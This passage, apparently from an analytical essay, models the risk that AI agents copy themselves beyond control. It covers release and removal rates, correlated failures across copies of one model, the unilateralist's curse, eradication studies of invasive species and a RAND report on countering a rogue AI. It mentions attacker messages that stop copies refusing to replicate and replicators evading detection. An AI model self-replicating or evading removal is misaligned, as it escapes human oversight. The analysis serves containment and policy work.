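With one release per 1,000 days, b at 0.1 and m at 0.3, the average number of replicators is 0.005. A typical lineage has one founder and an average of half a copy, and dies out in about four days. More than 99 percent of the time there are no replicators at all. Even with one release every ten days, the average would be half a replicator. For a million agents, one release every ten days means a λ of one in ten million, about 12,000 times the rate that gave a 99 percent chance of ten safe years when copying outpaced removal.

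Removal has to continue, but short interruptions are tolerable. Suppose policing stops and m falls to 0.05, so that a lineage grows at 0.05 per day. A lineage founded on the first day of a 30-day lapse will have four or five members on average when policing resumes, few enough for the police to handle. After a year-long lapse, the average would be about 84 million if there were enough machines, far more than police with a fixed daily limit on removals could handle.

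Each release also brings another chance of rescue, in which a copy changes into a type that outpaces removal. As in the earlier example, let one copy in a thousand change into a type with a reproduction number of 1.5. The table gives the chance that at least one lineage is rescued within ten years:

| Original reproduction number | One release per 1,000 days | One release every ten days |
|---|---|---|
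| 0.9 | 1% | 65% |
| 0.33 | 0.06% | 6% |

Keeping the reproduction number just below 1 is therefore much riskier than keeping it well below 1, especially if releases are frequent. Lineages die out in both cases if nothing changes, but a lineage with a number just below 1 makes 18 times as many copies before it does.

A growing population of agents can also produce more replicators than people can tolerate, even if every lineage dies out. If the number of agents doubles every year and λ stays the same, one release per 1,000 days becomes about one per day after ten years and about a thousand per day after twenty. The average number of replicators rises from 0.005 to about 5 and then to about 5,000. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves more generally that unauthorised copies can accumulate without limit if the authorised population that produces them keeps expanding. If police can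 remove at most a fixed number of replicators per day, they would eventually fall behind. Then m would drop and the lineages might stop dying out.

### What permanence requires

The hazard is the rate at which lasting lineages arise. In the first example, it is N × λ × w, or about 0.12 per year. The chance that no lasting lineage ever arises is e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over all future years. This chance is above zero only if H is finite.

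A constant hazard adds up to infinity, however small it is, so failure is certain in the end. Charles Galton Darwin's prediction that no world government could limit population for more than a few centuries rests on similar reasoning. A falling hazard may or may not be enough, depending on how fast it falls:

| Hazard | No failure in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
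| 0.12 every year | 30% | 0.0005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 in year 1, half that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 70% | 53% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.12 in year 1, then halving every year | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In the last case, H is only about 0.24, and nearly all of the risk comes in the first few years. Such a steep fall in the hazard would be hard to achieve while the number of agents was growing. If that number doubled every year, the failure rate per agent would have to fall by three quarters each year for the hazard to halve.

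However, prevention may need to last only until people can remove copies faster than replicators make them, when w and the hazard both fall to zero. If building that capacity took five years, there would be a 54 percent chance that the million agents in the first example produced no lasting lineage in that time. People would then have to sustain removal instead of prevention, which is easier because a brief lapse does no harm unless a release happens during it, and even then people can recover if the lineage is still small.

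### Agents that fail together

All these figures assume that agents fail independently, which is doubtful for a million copies of one model. The copies share any flaw in the model's weights, and they may all meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time. A faulty software update or a change to a website they all use could reach every copy within an hour. An attacker who finds a message that makes one copy stop refusing to replicate can send the same message to the rest.

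The table keeps the average failure rate at one in a billion per agent per day, but assumes that agents always fail in groups. Copying still outpaces removal, with b at 0.3 and m at 0.2:

| Agents that fail together | Average time between failures | Chance of a lasting lineage within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 days | 70% |
| 10 | 27 years | 30% |
| 1,000 | 2,700 years | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 270,000 years | 0.004% |

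Shared failures make a lasting lineage less likely, because the same average number of founders arrives on far fewer occasions. But when a large group does fail, the defences that work against a lone founder are of little use. Chance extinction offers practically no protection against a thousand founders, because all of their lineages would have to die out. Policing may also be too slow. If a lineage doubles every five days, police who can remove 1,000 copies a day could contain at most about 7,200 copies, so they could not contain a release of 10,000.

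Rescue also becomes almost certain. If a million agents began copying themselves at once with b at 0.1 and m at 0.3, they would take more than two months to die out and would make about half a million copies in that time. If one copy in a thousand changed into a type with a reproduction number of 1.5, about 167 lasting lineages would arise on average.

Shared failures are hard to measure too. Running a million copies for a day is a good test for failures that strike each agent separately, but it covers only one day of updates, outages and attacks. If a shared trigger occurs once in twenty years, the million copies could easily run for five years, or 1.8 billion agent-days, without encountering it. To look for such triggers, testers have to create them, which requires guessing what they might be.

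The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that large groups of agents can go wrong together. Most of the attackers ran on the same model, but they had also communicated through a message board, so shared weights were not the only reason they did so.

Developers can limit the size of a shared failure by running several different models, or by releasing each update to a few thousand agents before the rest. Staged updates would help only with triggers that come from the update itself. Running several models would protect against more kinds of trigger, but each additional model needs its own training and tests, and failures would probably be smaller but more frequent. That exchange is worthwhile only if police can handle the smaller failures.

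### Many developers, one decision

Even if λ were zero, a developer could build a replicator on purpose. A well-meaning developer might do so after misjudging the risk, and the more developers there are who can build one, the more likely it is that one of them will. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

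In their model, several agents separately estimate the value of some initiative to the common good, and each acts if its estimate is positive. Every estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one of n agents acts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, p, the chance that any one agent acts, is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one acts is then about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. For a much worse idea, with a true value of −3, p is 0.13 percent, and the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 3 percent with twenty developers and 74 percent with a thousand. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people could build a replicator,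 and publishing weights raises that number.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples involves real replicators. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it was a landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859. He imported a dozen or two from England for hunting and reportedly thought they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

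Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. People could do this by pooling their evidence, deferring to the group, or requiring a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where the true value also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need to know or estimate how many others could act, which would be hard for somebody with a downloaded model.

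*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it has less force against a specific ban on releasing replicators, which both Boudry and his critics support.

The model assumes that developers make errors independently. Developers who read the same research and talk to one another may make the same mistakes. For the same average error rate, this makes it less likely that at least one acts but more likely that many act at once. The model also assumes that everyone means well, so malicious developers are an additional risk. The same arithmetic applies to any agreement that needs everyone's consent. If ten companies must all agree to joint policing and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there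 is a 65 percent chance that at least one blocks it.

### How often eradication works

Campaigns to eradicate invasive species provide evidence of how often removal works after prevention fails. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, examined 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, of which 49 percent succeeded. Campaigns against small, isolated outbreaks did best, while those that covered a whole country succeeded 32 percent of the time. Of the four factors tested, which included how quickly authorities reacted, only the extent of the outbreak was clearly related to success.

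That seems to contradict the policing model, in which a few days' delay could decide the outcome. But a fast reaction helps mainly by keeping an outbreak small, so delay may have little effect of its own once the analysis accounts for size. Also, 74 percent of the authorities started within a year, which left fewer slow campaigns to compare.

Delay did matter in a larger set of 173 campaigns, which Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed by a different method:

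| Infested area | Start of the campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) | any time | 67% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | any time | 33% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | within 11 months of the first report | 47% |
| Above 4,905 hectares | later | 15% |

The exact cut-offs deserve little weight, because a computer chose them to separate successes from failures in this particular set of campaigns. The computer correctly classified only about two thirds of the campaigns it had not used to choose the cut-offs. Both analyses also counted unfinished campaigns as failures, so the true success rates may be higher.

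The setting also made a large difference. In the larger analysis, Pluess and colleagues found that 92 percent of campaigns in greenhouses succeeded. They suggest that greenhouse owners have a strong financial motive to act quickly. A company's data centre might be the closest equivalent for AI agents, since the owner controls the machines and has a reason to protect them. For small outbreaks, success rates were close to 90 percent when authorities banned the movement of plants and equipment that might carry the pest. Blocking the transfer of model weights out of an infected network would be similar.

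*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covers 672 attempts to eradicate insects and related animals. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were still in progress or had no known outcome. The success rate is 78 percent without the unresolved cases and 59 percent if all of them failed. Tobin and colleagues think successes were probably more likely to be reported than failures.

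Size mattered less here than in the other two studies, with the odds of success falling by a factor of only 1.3 for each tenfold increase in area. Detection mattered more. The odds were about eight times higher for easily detected species, such as moths that come to traps baited with their own scent, than for species that were hard to detect. Among feeding groups, success rates were lowest for insects that bore into wood. If the same holds for software, recognising replicators reliably might help more than deleting them faster, though a replicator might learn to avoid detection in ways that a moth can't.

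Eradication also has to reach the last survivors. Tobin and colleagues counted an eradication as successful only if searches had found nothing for at least two or three of the pest's generations. A replicator that copies itself every five days would pass that test after about two weeks without a detection, but a stored copy of its weights could still restart the lineage years later. Pluess and colleagues note a similar problem with weeds, whose seeds can survive in the soil long after the last plant has gone. Tobin and colleagues also warn that new arrivals may make eradication short-lived unless their numbers fall.

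Success rates of this kind would make eradication a useful but modest backup to prevention. If people could eradicate half of all established lineages, the million agents in the first example would have a 54 percent chance of going ten years without a lineage that nobody could remove. To raise that chance to 99 percent by eradication alone, people would have to eradicate more than 99 percent of established lineages.

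### The cost of acting late

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do if prevention and early removal had both failed and an AI that had spread around the world was about to cause a catastrophe. It examines three measures that one country might be able to take alone and at short notice.

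One option is to set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a near-maximum pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, buildings would shield many computers, and a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that people would need for their own defence, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.

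Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. Specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so prevention is of "paramount importance".

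This conclusion applies to a late and extreme stage. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and expects them to be essential to any overall strategy. Those are the measures that would matter against a lineage of a few hundred copies. The paper therefore gives a strong reason to stop a lineage while it is small, but does not show that prevention must be perfect.

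### Complete control or measurable thresholds

Müller and colleagues, who called for complete human control of AI reproduction, defended such caution with the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. People can disagree about which measures are cost-effective. Cutting λ from one in a billion to 8 in a trillion might cost far more than raising m above b, and the second measure would tolerate more failures.

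Rana and Singh accept the warning but think that regulators need measurable thresholds in order to enforce anything. Besides the checks and lineage records described earlier, they propose conditions that a developer must meet before releasing an agent system. Each condition affects one or more of the quantities in the model:

| Condition for release | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot obtain cloud servers by itself | lowers b |
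| The agent cannot deploy itself without supervision | lowers λ |
| Each version carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke | raises m |
| The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems | lowers λ and b |
| Somebody independent logs its high-risk actions | raises m |
| The agent passes shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions | raises m |

The letter's conditions are mostly yes-or-no rules, with no stated limit on how often an agent may break one. A rule that an agent must never deploy itself is hard to verify for the same reason complete control is, because no practical test can distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in a billion. The conditions also restrain only developers who comply, and revoking a signature does not stop a copy running on a machine where nobody checks signatures.

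Removal rates are much easier to measure. A regulator could place 100 harmless simulated replicators on a network without telling the people who police it, then count how many were left after a week. At a removal rate of 0.3 per day, about 12 would remain. That count would be consistent with true rates between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 per day, which is precise enough to show that removal was faster than an estimated copying rate of 0.1 per day. The main weakness of this test is that a real replicator might hide better than a simulated one.

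A regulator could therefore limit the reproduction number and how many agents receive an update at once. With a limit of 0.5 on the reproduction number, for instance, the copying rate could nearly double before lineages began to grow. The regulator would have to check that the limit holds wherever a replicator could run, including household devices that nobody monitors, because lineages could grow in one place even if the average across all machines were low.
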